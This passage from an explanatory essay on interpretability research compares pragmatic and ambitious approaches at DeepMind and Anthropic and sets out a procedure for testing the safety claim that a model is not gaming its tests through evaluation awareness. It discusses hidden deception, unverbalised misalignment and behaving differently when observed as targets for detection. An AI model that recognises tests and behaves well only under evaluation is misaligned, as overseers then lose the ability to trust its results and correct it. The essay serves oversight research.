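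Proofs of performance can cover every input, but so far they give useful bounds only for very small models or single layers. For larger models, a developer can make a narrower claim, such as that a known mechanism no longer affects the output on a stated set of prompts. Researchers can test this claim by intervening on the mechanism, since they have already found it.

### How much of a network to explain

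In December 2025, Nanda and colleagues announced that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had given up its aim of fully explaining how networks work. The team now takes an approach it calls pragmatic interpretability. It chooses a goal that matters for safety, finds a measurable task that stands in for that goal, and tries the simplest methods first.

Nanda and colleagues were disappointed by progress on full reverse engineering, including their own. They point to persistent SAE reconstruction error and to self-repair, which makes interventions hard to interpret. Meanwhile, models had started to show behaviour worth studying directly, such as evaluation awareness. Nanda and colleagues suspect that networks contain some clear structure along with a long tail of messy rules, and are willing to leave the tail unexplained. Leaving it unexplained is reasonable for finding a representation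 or building a monitor, but it means giving up on showing that a mechanism is absent. Nanda says that treating interpretability as a way to certify that a model contains no deception is a narrow view of its purpose.

One reader of the announcement replied that nobody can predict the practical benefits of the most important discoveries, and gave Newton and Darwin as examples. Nanda and colleagues concede that undirected research may produce the biggest breakthroughs. But they think most of the field already prefers such research, so an additional researcher should probably do something more practical.

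Anthropic has made a similar change. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey wrote that its team had historically tried to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable parts, but over the past year had moved towards work that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Its priorities now include monitoring misalignment that models don't express in words and finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour. The team also studies what models are thinking at several levels of abstraction. One of its coarser tools, described on Anthropic's team page, trains Claude to translate its own activations into readable text.

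The two laboratories reached similar positions for partly different reasons. DeepMind's team found that simple methods, including reading a model's written reasoning, often worked better than complicated ones. Lindsey's reasons include the growing risk that written reasoning will stop being informative. If that happens, researchers will need better tools for reading activations, but those tools may still be coarse, like probes.

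Leo Gao defends the original goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He argues that understanding a mechanism makes it much easier to find what is really going wrong, and that researchers are finding circuits that are simpler and more rigorously faithful. Cammarata is optimistic because he thinks a network's own neurons are already readable. He reports similar results in models with up to trillions of parameters, and proposes using AI agents to run experiments on neurons at scale.

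Cammarata counts 2% to 4% of poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron) as not yet understood. Even if he is right, a model with a million neurons would have 40,000 to 80,000 such poles. That share is small enough for describing how the model usually works, but it leaves far too many poles unexplained to rule out a hidden mechanism.

Other critics consider the whole project misguided. The AI Frontiers commentary compares neural networks to the weather, which nobody predicts by tracking molecules. It argues that no explanation short enough for a person to understand could capture terabytes of weights, and that shortening an explanation leaves out the rare cases, where the risks often are. It also lists disappointing results. Researchers spent months studying the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla and found neurons that seemed to perform a task, but these neurons explained less when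 the task's format changed slightly. A neuron in the language model BERT appeared to have a clear meaning until researchers used a different dataset.

The point about rare cases is the strongest of these and a serious problem for claims of absence. It applies equally to the commentary's own proposal to study patterns of activity across many neurons and ignore the mechanisms beneath them. The point about length is weaker, because an explanation of one incident doesn't have to describe terabytes of weights. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, also disputes that the record is poor and says the number of successes is rising fast.

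Some papers take positions between the pragmatic and ambitious camps. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (2025) argues that each camp gets something important right and misses something else. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues, asks whether understanding models makes them safer. It treats behavioural tests and internal evidence as complements, and lists false confidence from partial understanding among the risks. Barez and colleagues say it is unclear whether current methods are good enough for the most important failures that behavioural tests miss.

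Much of this disagreement seems to be about which claims are worth pursuing. Coarse tools have already helped with the first three kinds of claim in the table. Only a much more complete explanation could rule out a hidden mechanism, and whether to keep working towards that explanation depends on how likely the work is to succeed in time.

### A procedure for choosing the level of detail

Hu and colleagues argue that interpretability lacks a general logic for getting from results to claims about mechanisms. They propose asking what the right unit is, whether the network uses the information, what role each part plays, how the parts depend on each other, and what stays the same in other conditions. They stress that every answer depends on how researchers measured it. Researchers can revise earlier answers, including the choice of unit.

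A shorter procedure is enough to judge a particular safety claim. For example, a developer might want to claim that a model's good behaviour in tests isn't due to it recognising that it is being tested.

1. **State the claim, the inputs, the interventions and the number format.** "The model is not gaming our tests" is too vague. A testable version is that, on 3,000 stated scenarios in BF16, the model takes no misaligned action when the developer inhibits any of 14 stated directions. If it passes all 3,000 with a given direction inhibited, the failure rate under that intervention is at most about 0.1% on scenarios of this kind.
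2. **Choose the coarsest description that could show the claim to be false.** Single directions are a sensible start here, because inhibiting one could reveal misbehaviour. A list of important heads would be less useful if those heads also do many other things. If the claim needs a circuit, a slightly higher faithfulness score is not a good reason to prefer one candidate, since such scores can rank circuits wrongly.
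3. **Test one level finer.** The developer could split each direction into smaller groups of neurons or features and inhibit them separately. If one group affects awareness of tests and another affects ethical behaviour, the original direction was too coarse. Random directions of the same size should serve as a control at both levels.
4. **Report the remainder.** After inhibiting a direction, the developer should train a new probe to tell test scenarios from real conversations. If the probe still succeeds 95% of the time, the model may still be able to recognise tests, and the clean results are weak evidence for the claim. The report should also give the reconstruction error of any dictionary on these particular scenarios, because an average over ordinary text could hide a much larger error here.

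If something in the remainder could produce the harm, the developer can look for it at a finer level or make a weaker claim. If the model is already in use, the developer would also be wise to add a safeguard that doesn't depend on the explanation, such as requiring a person to approve all file deletions.
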